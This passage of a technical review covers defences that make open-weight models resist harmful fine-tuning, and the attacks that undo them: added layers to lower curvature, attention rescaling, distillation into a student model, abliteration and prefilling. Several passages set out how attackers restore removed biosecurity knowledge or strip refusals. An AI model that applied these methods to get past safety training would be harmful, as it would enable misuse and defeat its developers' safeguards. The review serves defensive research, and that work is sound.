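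Most of the SpecDef tests on language models changed the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. One test used a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned its knowledge of biosecurity. Without SpecDef, the attacker restored this knowledge in an average of 120 steps or fewer. With α = 10,000, every run at all five learning rates diverged after an average of 13 steps or fewer, meaning that the model's perplexity doubled and the attacker was left with a damaged model. The same α also stopped LoRA attacks on gpt-oss-20b. In a test on an image generator that had been trained not to produce nudity, the SpecDef version produced no nude images after a LoRA attack, while a version with IMMA produced 62 on average.

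Optimizers that estimate the curvature had easily undone the earlier defences but did not get around SpecDef. All three that Rosati and colleagues tried on the language model diverged once α was large enough. In a toy problem, classifying points from two intertwined spirals, SpecDef lowered Adam's best learning rate from 0.01 to 0.0000001 and its accuracy from 81% to 65%. The accuracy of KFAC, which estimates curvature, fell from 84% to 62%. Even an optimizer that uses the exact curvature relies on it staying roughly the same over the next step, and SpecDef also makes the curvature change faster.

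Too small an α can help the attacker, because the gradients grow but training doesn't yet diverge. After the attack, the image generator produced more nudity with SpecDef applied to a single layer at α = 1,000 than with no defence (408 detections against 311). In a separate test on Van Gogh's style, protection held at all five learning rates tested with α = 1,000,000, but with α = 10,000 it disappeared when the attacker lowered the learning rate to 0.000001.

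SpecDef has two more serious weaknesses. It blocks harmless fine-tuning as well as harmful, which removes one of the main reasons to release a model's weights. And an attacker who notices the extra layers can multiply each one with its neighbour to recover the original matrix. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this and did not try to hide the layers. They think SpecDef is useful in practice mainly for preventing accidents, such as a user unintentionally removing a model's safety training.

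### Adding layers to bring the curvature down

A defender might find a way to hide the change, so Rosati and colleagues looked for an attack that would work without finding and reversing it. They proved two theorems about that attack.

Rosati and colleagues' Theorem 7 shows that, in certain networks, a defender can raise the curvature without limit only by changing the weight matrices. These are networks whose inputs have a limited size and whose activation functions, the simple nonlinear steps between layers, have limited slopes and curvature. The inputs can contribute no more than their maximum size allows, and the activation functions no more than a roughly constant factor, which leaves only the weights. Rosati and colleagues argue that ordinary image and language models meet the theorem's conditions closely enough.

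Theorem 8 gives the price of undoing such a change. If a network has *n* layers and the largest singular value in any of them is *M*, an attacker can reduce it to

*M*^(1/*k*)

by adding at most (*k* − 1) × *n* layers, without changing the network's outputs. To see why, take a single layer with a largest singular value of *M* and split it into two layers with singular values of *r* and *M*/*r*. The larger of the two is as small as possible when they are equal, at the square root of *M*. With *k* layers, the best result is the *k*-th root. If *M* is one million, one added layer brings it down to 1,000, two bring it down to 100 and five bring it down to 10. In the scalar example, splitting the weight of 1,000 into three weights of 10 did the same thing.

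A defender can't easily stop the attacker by choosing a larger multiplier. To reduce *M* to some tolerable value *r*, the attacker needs to replace each original layer with about log *M* / log *r* layers. If *r* is 100, raising *M* from 10,000 to 100 million only increases this from two layers to four.

Rosati and colleagues first tested the attack on one layer of the unlearned Llama-3.1-8B, with a fixed learning rate. The table gives the number of steps until the model answered about 60% of the biosecurity questions correctly, with the corresponding root of α in brackets.

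| Layers added | α = 100,000 | α = 1 million | α = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Diverged | Diverged | Diverged |
| 1 | 130 steps (316) | Diverged (1,000) | Diverged (31,623) |
| 2 | 80 steps (46) | 100 steps (100) | Diverged (1,000) |
| 3 | 30 steps (18) | 30 steps (32) | 30 steps (178) |

Without SpecDef or added layers, the attack took 80 steps. The results fit the theorem well. Whatever α the defender had chosen, training failed when the root was 1,000 or more and worked when it was 316 or less.

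They then applied SpecDef to nearly every layer of SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a small language model whose safety training an attacker could otherwise undo within ten steps. This alone raised the number of parameters from 360 million to 876 million. Undoing it required the following increases on top of that:

| Defender's multiplier α | Parameters needed, relative to the SpecDef model |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 4 times |
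| 1 million | About 6 times |
| 10 million | About 10 times |

These multiples are rough. For the largest α, the paper also gives a total of 4.99 billion parameters, which is only 5.7 times 876 million. Memory use rose by the same factor, from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. The attack needed more added layers here than in the test on one layer, because moderately large singular values in many layers multiply.

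The added layers require extra compute and memory only during training. They have no activation functions between them, so the attacker can afterwards multiply each group back into a single matrix, restoring the model's normal size and speed. If an ordinary attack costs tens of dollars, a tenfold increase brings it to hundreds. For the largest open-weight models, the extra memory could be a real obstacle, since few people can fine-tune a model with a trillion parameters, let alone several trillion. The full attack has so far worked on a model with 360 million parameters.

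### Defences that do not raise the curvature

Rosati and colleagues say in their main text that the attack applies to any method that works by making harmful training take longer, but their appendix supports a narrower claim. They found that models protected by earlier defences such as TAR and RepNoise have weights with singular values much like those of the original model, none above about 15. These defences therefore do not slow training the way SpecDef does. Rosati and colleagues think they instead make the loss unusually flat in the directions the attacker needs, and write that their framework "does not rule out these resistance methods as a class".

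A different way of rewriting the weights weakened these defences anyway. Rosati and colleagues took seven defended models and a learning rate at which none had reached 60% on the biosecurity questions within 510 steps. They then raised the curvature slightly by applying SpecDef to 20 layers of each model, with α = 10. Six of the models now passed 60%, after averages of 23 to 196 steps. The seventh, TAR, averaged 51% after 70 steps, and at least one of its runs diverged.

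After the same change, the undefended model also learned in 20 steps instead of 100. A small α therefore seems to act partly like a higher learning rate, and these defences had already failed at higher learning rates. The result is so far weaker evidence of a separate vulnerability, but it confirms that the defences depend on the exact weights the defender released.

CondNum, by Zheng and colleagues, slows training by increasing the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. Rewriting the weights can undo this too, at least in simple cases. In the earlier example, where the loss is ½(100*a*² + *b*²), suppose the attacker replaces *a* with *c*/10 and trains *c*. The loss becomes ½(*c*² + *b*²), both curvatures are 1, and gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 reaches the minimum in one step. Zheng and colleagues point out that an immunized linear model can do its original task exactly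 as well as before if its transformation of the data is invertible. But such a transformation also preserves all the information the attacker needs.

Li and colleagues found a related weakness that involves changing the data. CondNum squeezes a model's representations of the attacker's images into fewer directions, but tiny changes to the pixels can spread them out again. On one set of car photographs, this lowered the similarity gap ratio, which measures the remaining protection, from 21.0 to −2.3. On another, the changes restored only about half of the lost spread, and the ratio fell from 35.6 to 26.6.

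### Rescaling the attention layers

Li and colleagues also tested a rewriting that adds no parameters. They applied it to all 32 attention layers of Stable Diffusion, after immunizing the model with IMMA or CLAMP. An attention layer has four weight matrices, called query, key, value and output. The layer multiplies queries by keys to calculate how much each part of its input matters, then passes the values through the output matrix. Multiplying the query and output matrices by a factor *c* and dividing the key and value matrices by *c* therefore leaves the layer's output unchanged.

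Rescaling changes the effect of fine-tuning. Suppose a query weight is 2 and a key weight is 3, so their product is 6. If fine-tuning adds 0.1 to the key weight, the product rises by 0.2. After rescaling with *c* = 10, the weights are 20 and 0.3, and adding the same 0.1 to the key weight raises the product by 2. Changes to the query weight have a tenth of their previous effect on the product.

The attacker then fine-tuned with LoRA as usual. Averaged over five artists, the similarity gap ratios were:

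| Rescaling factor | IMMA | CLAMP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 29.5 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 23.6 |
| 10 | 8.1 | 9.6 |

The ratio fell for every artist with both defences. With *c* = 10, the unprotected model imitated the artists slightly worse, by an average of 0.021 on the similarity scale, while the immunized models imitated them better, by an average of 0.053 with IMMA and 0.088 with CLAMP. The ratio therefore fell mostly because the protection weakened, and less because the unprotected model got worse.

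This attack takes little effort and is rather crude, since it used the same factor in every layer and required no knowledge of how either defence worked. Its effect is also hard to separate from that of a change in learning rate. Rescaling makes updates to two of the four matrices ten times as strong, and raising the learning rate tenfold had weakened both defences at least as much. An attacker who can choose the learning rate may therefore gain little by also rescaling. But a defender who somehow made a model robust to every learning rate would still have to deal with attackers who change the balance between the matrices.

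Li and colleagues tested this on image generation only, and the protection didn't disappear completely.

### Opposed gradients under a change of weights

SEAM instead sets the harmful and benign gradients against each other and does not depend on slowing harmful training. Adding layers to lower the curvature lets an attacker take larger steps, but larger steps made SEAM's models collapse. Theorem 8 therefore gives no reason to expect the same attack to work against SEAM.

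A rewriting could still change the angle between the two gradients. Suppose the attacker writes the original weights as θ = *A*φ, where *A* is an invertible matrix, and trains φ. By the chain rule, a gradient *g* in the original weights becomes *A*ᵀ*g* in the new ones. If the two gradients are exactly opposed, then

*g*_b = −*s* *g*ₐ

for some positive number *s*. Multiplying both sides by *A*ᵀ gives

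*A*ᵀ*g*_b = −*s* *A*ᵀ*g*ₐ

so the new gradients are exactly opposed as well. No linear change of the weights can alter this, and Li and colleagues' rescaling is such a change. The result even extends to added layers at the moment training starts, because the chain rule still multiplies both gradients by the same matrix.

Gradients that are only partly opposed have no such protection. In the earlier two-weight example, the harmful gradient was (−1, 0.2), the benign one was (0.9, 0.3), and their cosine was −0.87. Suppose the attacker replaces the first weight with one tenth of a new weight. The first entry of each gradient shrinks to a tenth, which gives (−0.1, 0.2) and (0.09, 0.3). The cosine becomes

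(−0.009 + 0.06) / (0.224 × 0.313) ≈ 0.73

and the gradients now point in broadly similar directions. With a learning rate of 0.1, a step down the new harmful gradient changes the original weights by (0.001, −0.02). To a first approximation, the losses change by

harmful loss: −1 × 0.001 + 0.2 × (−0.02) = −0.005

benign loss: 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.3 × (−0.02) = −0.0051

Before the rewriting, a step down the harmful gradient at this learning rate raised the benign loss by 0.084. After it, both the harmful and benign losses fall, even though the attacker trains only on harmful data.

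The attacker again makes slower progress. The original step lowered the harmful loss by 0.104, about 20 times as much as the step after rewriting. A higher learning rate can make up for some of this, but the curvature limits how high it can go. The closer the gradients are to pointing in exactly opposite directions, the more extreme the rewriting has to be.

The effect also depends on which weights the attacker rescales. If the attacker shrinks the second weight's influence instead of the first's, the gradients become (−1, 0.02) and (0.9, 0.03), and their cosine falls to about −0.999, which strengthens the trap. A uniform rescaling like the one Li and colleagues used could make SEAM's gradients either more or less opposed. To get a reliable result, an attacker would have to tailor the change to the model, and would lose one of the main advantages of the memory split, which worked without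 any study of the program.

A linear change also cannot create a direction that lowers both the loss on harmful tasks and the loss on general ability. It can only make the optimizer favour one that already exists. An attacker can do this more directly by training for harm and general ability together. Joint training keeps adjusting as the gradients change, whereas a rewriting chosen at the start may stop helping after a few steps. Similarly, if the gradients of the two losses are exactly opposed at the released weights, this protects the defender only at those weights.

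How well SEAM would withstand having its weights rewritten therefore depends on how close its gradients are to exactly opposite, which remains uncertain. They seem very unlikely to be exactly opposite across billions of weights, because the objective rewards a lower cosine but does not force it to −1.

CTRAP has no comparable case in which the trap is certain to survive. Its defender prepares one particular place for the attacker to land, a single plain gradient step away from the released weights. In the new weights φ, the same kind of step moves the original weights by

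−α *A* *A*ᵀ *g*

instead of −α*g*, so the attacker generally lands somewhere else. This need not defeat the defence, which also worked against long LoRA runs whose steps were quite different from the simulated one. The region that leads to collapse must therefore be larger than a single point, but nobody can tell from those tests how far it extends in the directions a rewriting would favour.

Neither Rosati and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tried rewriting the weights of a model protected by SEAM or CTRAP. Rosati and colleagues mention both methods but left them out, partly because neither came with a public model and they found the papers too late. They also thought the test would be less interesting because they read the papers' own results as already showing that harmful fine-tuning could defeat the defences.

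## Distillation and direct use, which leave the released weights untrained

Every attack discussed so far ends with someone training the released weights, sometimes after rewriting them. A collapse defence depends on that training, because it has no effect until an attacker takes a gradient step. Running a model takes no gradient steps, so the weights stay the same regardless of what the prompts are or how many there are.

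The defender also wants the released model to work well, or there would be little point in releasing it. An attacker can exploit a working model without training it, either by distilling it into another model or by using its answers directly to cause harm.

### Training a student on the teacher's answers

In distillation, one model, the teacher, responds to a large number of prompts, and someone trains another model, the student, to respond in the same way. Companies do this routinely to get small models that cost less to run. The usual loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities for the next word are from the teacher's. If the teacher gives a word the probability *p* and the student gives it *q*, the loss is

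the sum over all words of *p* × log(*p* / *q*)

Suppose there are only three possible words. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The loss is about 0.236 − 0.081 − 0.069, or 0.085. It is zero only when the two models give the same probabilities.

A company that hosts its own model usually shows customers only the text, so a student model has to be trained on the text the teacher model generates. Anyone who has the weights can calculate the teacher's probability for every possible next word, which gives the student more to learn from at each word. They can also run as many queries as their hardware allows, with no provider watching for suspicious patterns.

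The loss depends only on the teacher's outputs, whereas a trap is in the teacher's weights. The earlier two-layer network, with weights of 1,000 and 0.001, outputs 1 but fails to train at any learning rate above 0.000002. Suppose a student with the same two layers starts with both weights at 0.5 and learns to output 1. Its weights stay equal during training, so both end at 1. The student computes the same function as the teacher, but its largest curvature is 1² + 1² = 2 instead of a million, so it can train at learning rates up to about 1.

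Much the same should be true of SEAM. When an attacker rewrites the released weights, the chain rule relates the new gradients to the old ones, so exactly opposed gradients stay opposed. No such rule relates a student's gradients to its teacher's, and nothing in distillation makes the student's harmful and benign gradients oppose each other. The student will therefore probably respond to fine-tuning much as an ordinary model would.

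However, a model's outputs can pass on traits that don't appear in them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an effect found by Cloud and colleagues, who told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. A student model fine-tuned only on those numbers sometimes developed a preference for cats too. Cloud and colleagues theorize that if both models start from the same weights, training on the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. A student that starts from the same model as the defender did might therefore pick up some of the trap, but an attacker who has that unprotected model hardly needs the protected one.

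The effect may also be broader than the theory implies. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that preferences can pass between models that do not share starting weights, training data, size or architecture, and that this does not require LoRA. Unlike a preference, however, a trap does not affect what a model writes, only what happens when someone trains it. It is unknown whether a trap could pass to a student in this way.

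### What passes over and what may not

A student model can learn general ability from a teacher's ordinary answers because those answers display it. An explanation of a proof, for example, shows both the reasoning and the result. The student can't learn harmful knowledge this way if the teacher lacks it, since none of the answers will contain it. If the teacher has the knowledge but refuses to share it, the student trains on refusals and learns to refuse.

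An attacker might distil the released model's general ability into a student model, then fine-tune the student on harmful data. The released model would only have to answer ordinary questions, as the defender intended. Because fine-tuning starts from the student's weights, which the defender never trained, the attacker may gain harmful ability without losing general ability.

A few harmful examples may be enough if the student has only learned to refuse, as they were for GPT-3.5 Turbo. If the student lacks specialist knowledge, the attacker has to supply it in the training data, even if the teacher had that knowledge but its outputs didn't contain it.

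### Same answers, different response to training

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an unlearned model can be distilled into a student without passing on its hidden ability in the forbidden subject. The goal was to stop unlearned models from quickly relearning that subject.

They first trained a small language model, with 100 million weights, on equal amounts of English and Korean. Korean stood in for the dangerous ability. They also trained a model on English alone, to show what complete removal would look like. They then trained two students to match the outputs of the English-only model. One student was the bilingual model, and the other started from random weights. Both matched the English-only model almost perfectly.

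Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned both students and the English-only model on Korean for 500 steps. They tried ten learning rates and counted the one that worked best for the attacker. The student that had once been trained on Korean recovered it quickly. The student that had started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the English-only model. They got the same pattern with a 300-million-weight model that was supposed to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division.

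The two students gave nearly the same answers but responded very differently to fine-tuning. This is good evidence that a model's outputs do not determine how it will respond to training, and therefore that distillation can copy a model's answers without copying its trap.

A defender rarely has a perfect model to copy, so Lee and colleagues repeated the test with teachers produced by three ordinary unlearning methods. The best arithmetic teacher still solved 80% of the permitted addition and subtraction problems but only 1.3% of the forbidden ones. The unlearned models soon relearned what they had lost. Students trained from random weights to copy them took much longer, and some were nearly as slow as a model trained on filtered data. The benefit was smaller with worse teachers, such as one that solved only 62% of the permitted problems and still solved 6.8% of the forbidden ones.

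The student probably doesn't inherit the trap, but it also lacks any harmful knowledge hidden in the teacher. The attacker then has to train it on that subject almost from scratch.

The reason the students were slow is less certain. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that resistance to fine-tuning depends on how the weights represent a function, as well as on the information they contain. Lee and colleagues' students may have been slow partly because they had fresh weights. If so, the attacker loses less by distilling than the results suggest. Either way, the student does not simply inherit the teacher's response to training.

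None of these teachers had a collapse defence. No one appears to have published an experiment that distils a model protected by SEAM, CTRAP or a similar method and then fine-tunes the student on harmful data. There are strong reasons to expect distillation to remove the trap, but they come from how distillation works and from tests on other kinds of teacher.

### What distillation costs, and what it buys

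Rosati and colleagues exclude attackers who have the budget to distil a model or train one from scratch. *Gradient Immunity* (2026), which proposes a defence that keeps a small part of the model locked, similarly excludes attackers with much greater resources, because they could train or repurpose a separate harmful model and protecting the released one would matter less.

This seems reasonable if the student starts from random weights. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, those students took as many training steps as the original models had. To save computing time, they also tried damaging the unlearned model and using distillation to repair it. They replaced its weights with

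(1 − α) × old weights + α × β × random noise

where α sets how much of the old model to remove and β sets the strength of the noise. A higher α made the repaired model more resistant to relearning but also made the repair take longer. At its strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% of the computing power. With α = 0.6, the repair needed about 35% of the original training text in the language test and 20% in the arithmetic test.

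They could not afford anything like that for Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with two billion weights. Google had trained it on two trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Lee and colleagues repaired it with 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of that amount, in a run of about seven hours on one H200, a high-end AI chip. With so little training, heavier damage was hard to repair:

| Share of the old weights removed (α) | Score on a broad knowledge test after repair |
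|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25%, the same as guessing |

Low-compute distillation works only if the student model keeps most of the teacher's weights, and the student might then keep part of any trap in them.

A full run on 20% of Gemma's original training text would use 400 billion tokens, more than 1,300 times as many as the seven-hour run. By rough extrapolation, that would take over 9,000 hours on the same chip, or about $28,000 at $3 an hour. A model with 70 billion weights would need about 35 times as much computation per token, bringing the cost to around a million dollars, compared with tens of dollars for Casper and colleagues' fine-tuning.

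But a student can start from weights that are already trained. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an already capable open model, on a larger model's responses to 10,000 prompts. Jiang says a few thousand queries to a commercial model cost tens of dollars. With an open-weight teacher, the attacker pays only for computing time. The kind of attacker that Rosati and colleagues do consider can therefore afford to distill into an existing model, and excluding this along with training from scratch is too generous to the defender.

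The attacker's gain depends on which other open models exist. If an unprotected model is just as good, the attacker can fine-tune that one and ignore the protected model. An attacker could do this in the published tests of SEAM and CTRAP, since the undefended versions of the models are freely available. A collapse defence is useful mainly when the protected model is clearly better than the unprotected ones at something the attacker needs. Distillation could then transfer part of the advantage, but a few thousand answers are unlikely to transfer all of it, and the attacker would probably have to spend more to close a larger gap.

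Distillation does well on two of the four marks of a generic attack. It breaks an assumption that every collapse defence shares, and the attacker does not have to know which trap the model contains. But the student is likely to be worse than the teacher, whereas a program cracked by splitting memory worked as well as the original. Distillation also takes few resources only if the attacker already has a good student to start from.

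### Making open-weight models hard to distil

A defender could try to make the teacher's answers useless for training a student. *Undistillable* (2021) introduced the "nasty teacher", a network that performs almost as well as a normal one but makes its students much worse. *Distilling the Undistillable* (2022) reported that students could still learn from such a teacher.

Dionicio and colleagues (2025), in *Undistillable Open Language Models with Teacher Scrambling*, point out that even if nobody could modify an open-weight model, an attacker could distil it into one that can be modified. Their method, teacher scrambling, trains the model to hide the information carried by its ranking of less likely words.

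Suppose a model completing "The capital of France is" gives Paris 90%, Lyon 6%, Rome 3% and "banana" 1%. A student can learn from the order of the last three that Lyon and Rome are the right kind of answer. A scrambled model still puts Paris first but might put "banana" second. In a test by Dionicio and colleagues, scrambled probabilities were worse for training than having no ranking of the other words. Students of a scrambled teacher did worse than models trained with label smoothing, a standard technique that gives most of the probability to the correct word and divides the rest equally among the others.

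This removes an advantage that open weights give the attacker, but probably not the whole threat. A useful model still has to produce good text, and a student model can learn from that text alone, as it would with a commercial model. To prevent this too, the defender would have to make the text unsuitable for training while keeping the model useful.

Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, try to do this by changing the teacher's weights. They present the method as a way to protect a company's intellectual property, but because the change is in the weights, a defender could in principle release such a model openly. They use reinforcement learning to raise

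task score − β × distance from the original teacher + η × distance from a chosen student

Here, distance means the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two models' outputs. With a positive η, the teacher learns to solve problems in ways unlike the student's, which makes its guidance hard to follow. These teachers kept their performance, but their students' performance collapsed. With a negative η, the same method made teachers easier to learn from.

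Distillation is unreliable even without a defence. In one of Zhan and colleagues' preliminary tests, the student had 1.7 billion weights and the teacher 32 billion. On a hard knowledge test, the teacher favoured the student's wrong answers over its right ones for about 66% of questions. An attacker may therefore have to try several teachers or training methods.

The chosen student in this formula is another simulated attacker. The defender trains the teacher to be unhelpful to one student model and hopes it will be just as unhelpful to other students. Someone who has the weights can pick any student, and can also try retraining the teacher to remove the guard. Nobody seems to have combined such a guard with a collapse defence. The combination would have to prevent both harmful fine-tuning and distillation.

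### Defences that need a server

Most work on preventing distillation concerns commercial models that customers reach through an API, where the company runs the model on its own servers and controls how it generates text and what the customer sees. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), for example, alters the teacher model's choice of words so that its reasoning becomes poor training material, which also makes the teacher somewhat less accurate. Someone who runs an open-weight model can generate text in the normal way, so these defences don't protect a self-destructing model. Tests of them do show how hard it is to stop a student model from learning from useful answers.

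Jiang tested nine such defences on three benchmarks. They included paraphrasing the answers, replacing some with wrong ones and cutting them short. In 26 of the 27 combinations, the student kept at least 93% of the score it reached without a defence. The exception was on competition mathematics, where giving only the final answer, without the reasoning, cut the student's score from 67.8% to 31.4%. The same defence did not reduce the student's programming ability, presumably because the finished code is itself a worked solution.

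Jiang's attacker used every answer exactly as it came. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, studied students that adapt. They gave each answer a value *v* for how much it helps a student learn, and worked out the best strategy for each side. The defender should multiply an answer's usual probability by a factor proportional to exp(−λ*v*), so that the most instructive answers become rare. The student should give each answer it receives a weight proportional to exp(η*v*). Together these give

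usual probability × exp((η − λ) × *v*)

If η equals λ, the student cancels the defence completely. This is an ideal case, because an attacker has a limited number of answers and can only estimate their value. In tests on mathematics, adaptive students scored roughly 50% higher than passive ones against the best existing defences. Allouah and colleagues regard this as a lower bound on what leaks, because their students only weighted the answers they already had.

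Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (September 2026) found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that researchers had been measuring the damage to student models too early. They trained students on answers protected by antidistillation sampling, which reduced the teacher's own accuracy by 10%, 30% or 86%, and then gave the students reinforcement learning. At the two lower levels, the students did worse at first, but after reinforcement learning they were almost as good as a student of an unprotected teacher. At the highest level the damage lasted, mainly because the teacher had become so inaccurate.

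They also tested the common practice of showing customers a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full reasoning. For two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, students that relied on the summaries performed about as well as students that had the full reasoning, again after reinforcement learning. All the tests used mathematics problems, and the students had at most three billion weights, so the result may not hold for other subjects or much larger models.

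These students benefited from further training, just as a harmful student would. A fair test of whether a self-destructing model is also undistillable would have to include the fine-tuning that the attacker wants to do after distillation.

In *Antidistillation is Cheap*, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) describe a newer API defence that changes the style of a model's reasoning only for users whom the company suspects of distillation. The student models they tested learned less from the altered answers. But the method requires the company to recognise suspicious users, and whoever releases a model's weights does not know who is using them.

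### Asking the released model

An attacker may not need a second model if the released one already contains enough knowledge. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested this in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, using models protected by SEAM and by the version of TAR meant to keep a model refusing. Without gradient training, they raised the rate of harmful responses to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model and the set of requests. The starting rates were below 10%, except for one TAR model that already gave harmful responses to 29% of one set. The highest rates count a request as successful if any of many attempts worked, so a single attempt would usually succeed less often.

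Kuo and colleagues argue that these defences assume an attacker has to teach the model harmful behaviour, when pretraining has already given it much of the relevant knowledge and fine-tuning often only has to stop it from refusing. They also propose a partial fix.

In the earlier notation, the trap lowers V(U(θ; X, L)), the model's value to an attacker after harmful fine-tuning, but not V(θ), its value as released. An attacker can use whichever version is more valuable. Training the model to refuse harmful requests, as SEAM does, lowers V(θ) for someone who only prompts it, but the knowledge needed to answer those requests can remain in the weights.

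A poor score on a test of dangerous knowledge does not prove that the model has lost that knowledge either. In one comparison by Tamirisa and colleagues, a model trained to be as uncertain as possible about biosecurity scored only 33.2% on questions about it. After fine-tuning, it averaged 65.8%, not far below the undefended model's 70.5%. Some of that gain could be new learning from the attacker's data. But Lee and colleagues' students with random starting weights gave the same kind of poor answers and recovered much more slowly, which suggests that the knowledge in models like this one had mostly been suppressed rather than removed.

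A trap against training does not remove knowledge from the model. At best, it protects against the harm an attacker could do by fine-tuning the model to add knowledge or bring out what it already knows. The defender also has to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start, for example by filtering the training data, or remove it later. An attacker who needs more than the released model knows still has to train something, but that could be a student model or another open model.

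## Safeguards that depend less on how the attacker trains

A software company can release a trial version of a program that lacks the code for saving files. An attacker can't enable saving by tampering with the program's checks, because they would have to write the missing code. Developers of open-weight models can do something similar by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data.

### Leaving the knowledge out

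In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove text that could help someone make a biological weapon. A first filter flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list, such as "pathogen", and more than 90% of documents passed. A small model trained to recognise the unwanted text could then review the flagged documents to keep harmless biology in the data. The strictest version skipped this review and dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

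O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subjects. Two runs changed every weight and two used LoRA. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, which the researchers say is more than ten times as long as earlier defences lasted. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles didn't bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful text.

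Filtering did not measurably reduce general ability on tests of broad knowledge, common sense and reading. But the models were fairly weak, trained on 550 billion tokens, and the filter also removed many harmless documents. Filtering could have side effects that standard tests miss, especially in a stronger model.

If facts are in neither the model nor the attacker's dataset, the attacker cannot supply them by switching optimizers, rewriting the weights or distilling the model. The defender assumes that the attacker lacks the data or computing power to teach the model the subject, and does not have to predict how the attacker will train.

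Data is probably a larger obstacle for the attacker than compute. The longest attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, or roughly $100 at $3 an hour per chip. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands. But the public dataset they used, together with its tests, reportedly cost over $200,000 to make, and they think good fine-tuning data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert time. That estimate is uncertain because nobody knows how much effort it takes to build a dataset that works. An attacker might also generate training text with another open model that already knows the subject, so filtering one model's training data helps less if equally capable unfiltered models are available.

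The strictly filtered model did much worse in an outside test. Rosati and colleagues attacked it along with nine other earlier defences, and at their highest learning rate it exceeded 60% on the biosecurity questions after an average of 126 steps. No other defence lasted as long at that rate, but 126 steps is far fewer than 10,000. At a third of that learning rate, the model was still at 47.6% after 510 steps.

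Part of the gap may come from how the two groups measured knowledge. A model that learns to exploit multiple-choice tests can gain many points without learning much biology. For example, always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the full set of biosecurity questions. O'Brien and colleagues therefore left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version where the model never saw the options side by side. The attacks also differed in other ways, so the 10,000-step figure is not a general guarantee.

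A more basic weakness of the filtered models is that they can use information they were never taught. O'Brien and colleagues used another language model to help write 1,000 questions about the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. An attacker could therefore give the model a search tool instead of training it. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the abstracts, but none of the combined defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

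It is unclear how much this matters in practice. If a search tool can find the information, the attacker could have found it without the model. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do. The same may be true of models, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test in large models.

Filtering also suits some dangers better than others. It seems to work for precise technical knowledge that appears in a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues attacked models that another team had trained on data with toxic and harmful text removed, and these were not consistently harder to fine-tune than models trained on unfiltered data. A model apparently needs no special facts to be rude or to go along with a harmful request. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, and it is unclear whether a filter can separate the two. Filtering can fail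 in biology as well. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss, in which one version of filtering was ineffective.

O'Brien and colleagues tried to replace the missing knowledge with falsehoods by having a language model rewrite the biology texts with errors and adding the results to the training data. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the biosecurity questions.

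### Simulating more attackers

A defender who can't retrain a model from scratch can simulate more kinds of attack. Kuo and colleagues did this after showing that models protected by SEAM and TAR were vulnerable to two attacks that involve no gradient training. Abliteration, the stronger of the two, edits the weights to suppress the internal signal that makes a model refuse. Prefilling starts the model's answer with a few compliant words.

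Their defence, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), simulates the edit during training. In each round, the defender abliterates one layer at a time and keeps the edit that most helps the model produce harmful answers. If θ̃ stands for the edited weights, the defender then lowers

γ₁ × −log(loss on harmful answers at θ̃) + γ₂ × loss on acceptable answers at θ

where the two γs set the balance between the terms. The first term falls as the edited model gets worse at harmful answers. Like TAR, ART computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones.

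The table shows how often abliteration got harmful answers from two models, Gemma3-1B and Llama3.1-8B:

| Model | Existing defence | Without ART | With ART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | None | 93% | 49% |
| Gemma3-1B | SEAM | 80% | 64% |
| Gemma3-1B | TAR | 76% | 55% |
| Llama3.1-8B | None | 99% | 65% |
| Llama3.1-8B | SEAM | 98% | 78% |
| Llama3.1-8B | TAR | 83% | 67% |

Kuo and colleagues put the gain from ART at 10% to 20% across abliteration, prefilling and the two combined, but abliteration still worked on about half to three quarters of requests. ART also made the otherwise undefended Gemma model refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none, although it reduced such refusals in the TAR version.

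Kuo and colleagues also tested ordinary fine-tuning on Llama3.1-8B. Afterwards, the undefended model gave harmful answers to 76.6% of requests and the SEAM version to 73.4%. This is a poor result for SEAM, but they had trained their own copy on a different dataset, and a harmfulness rate alone doesn't measure how much general ability the attacked model kept.

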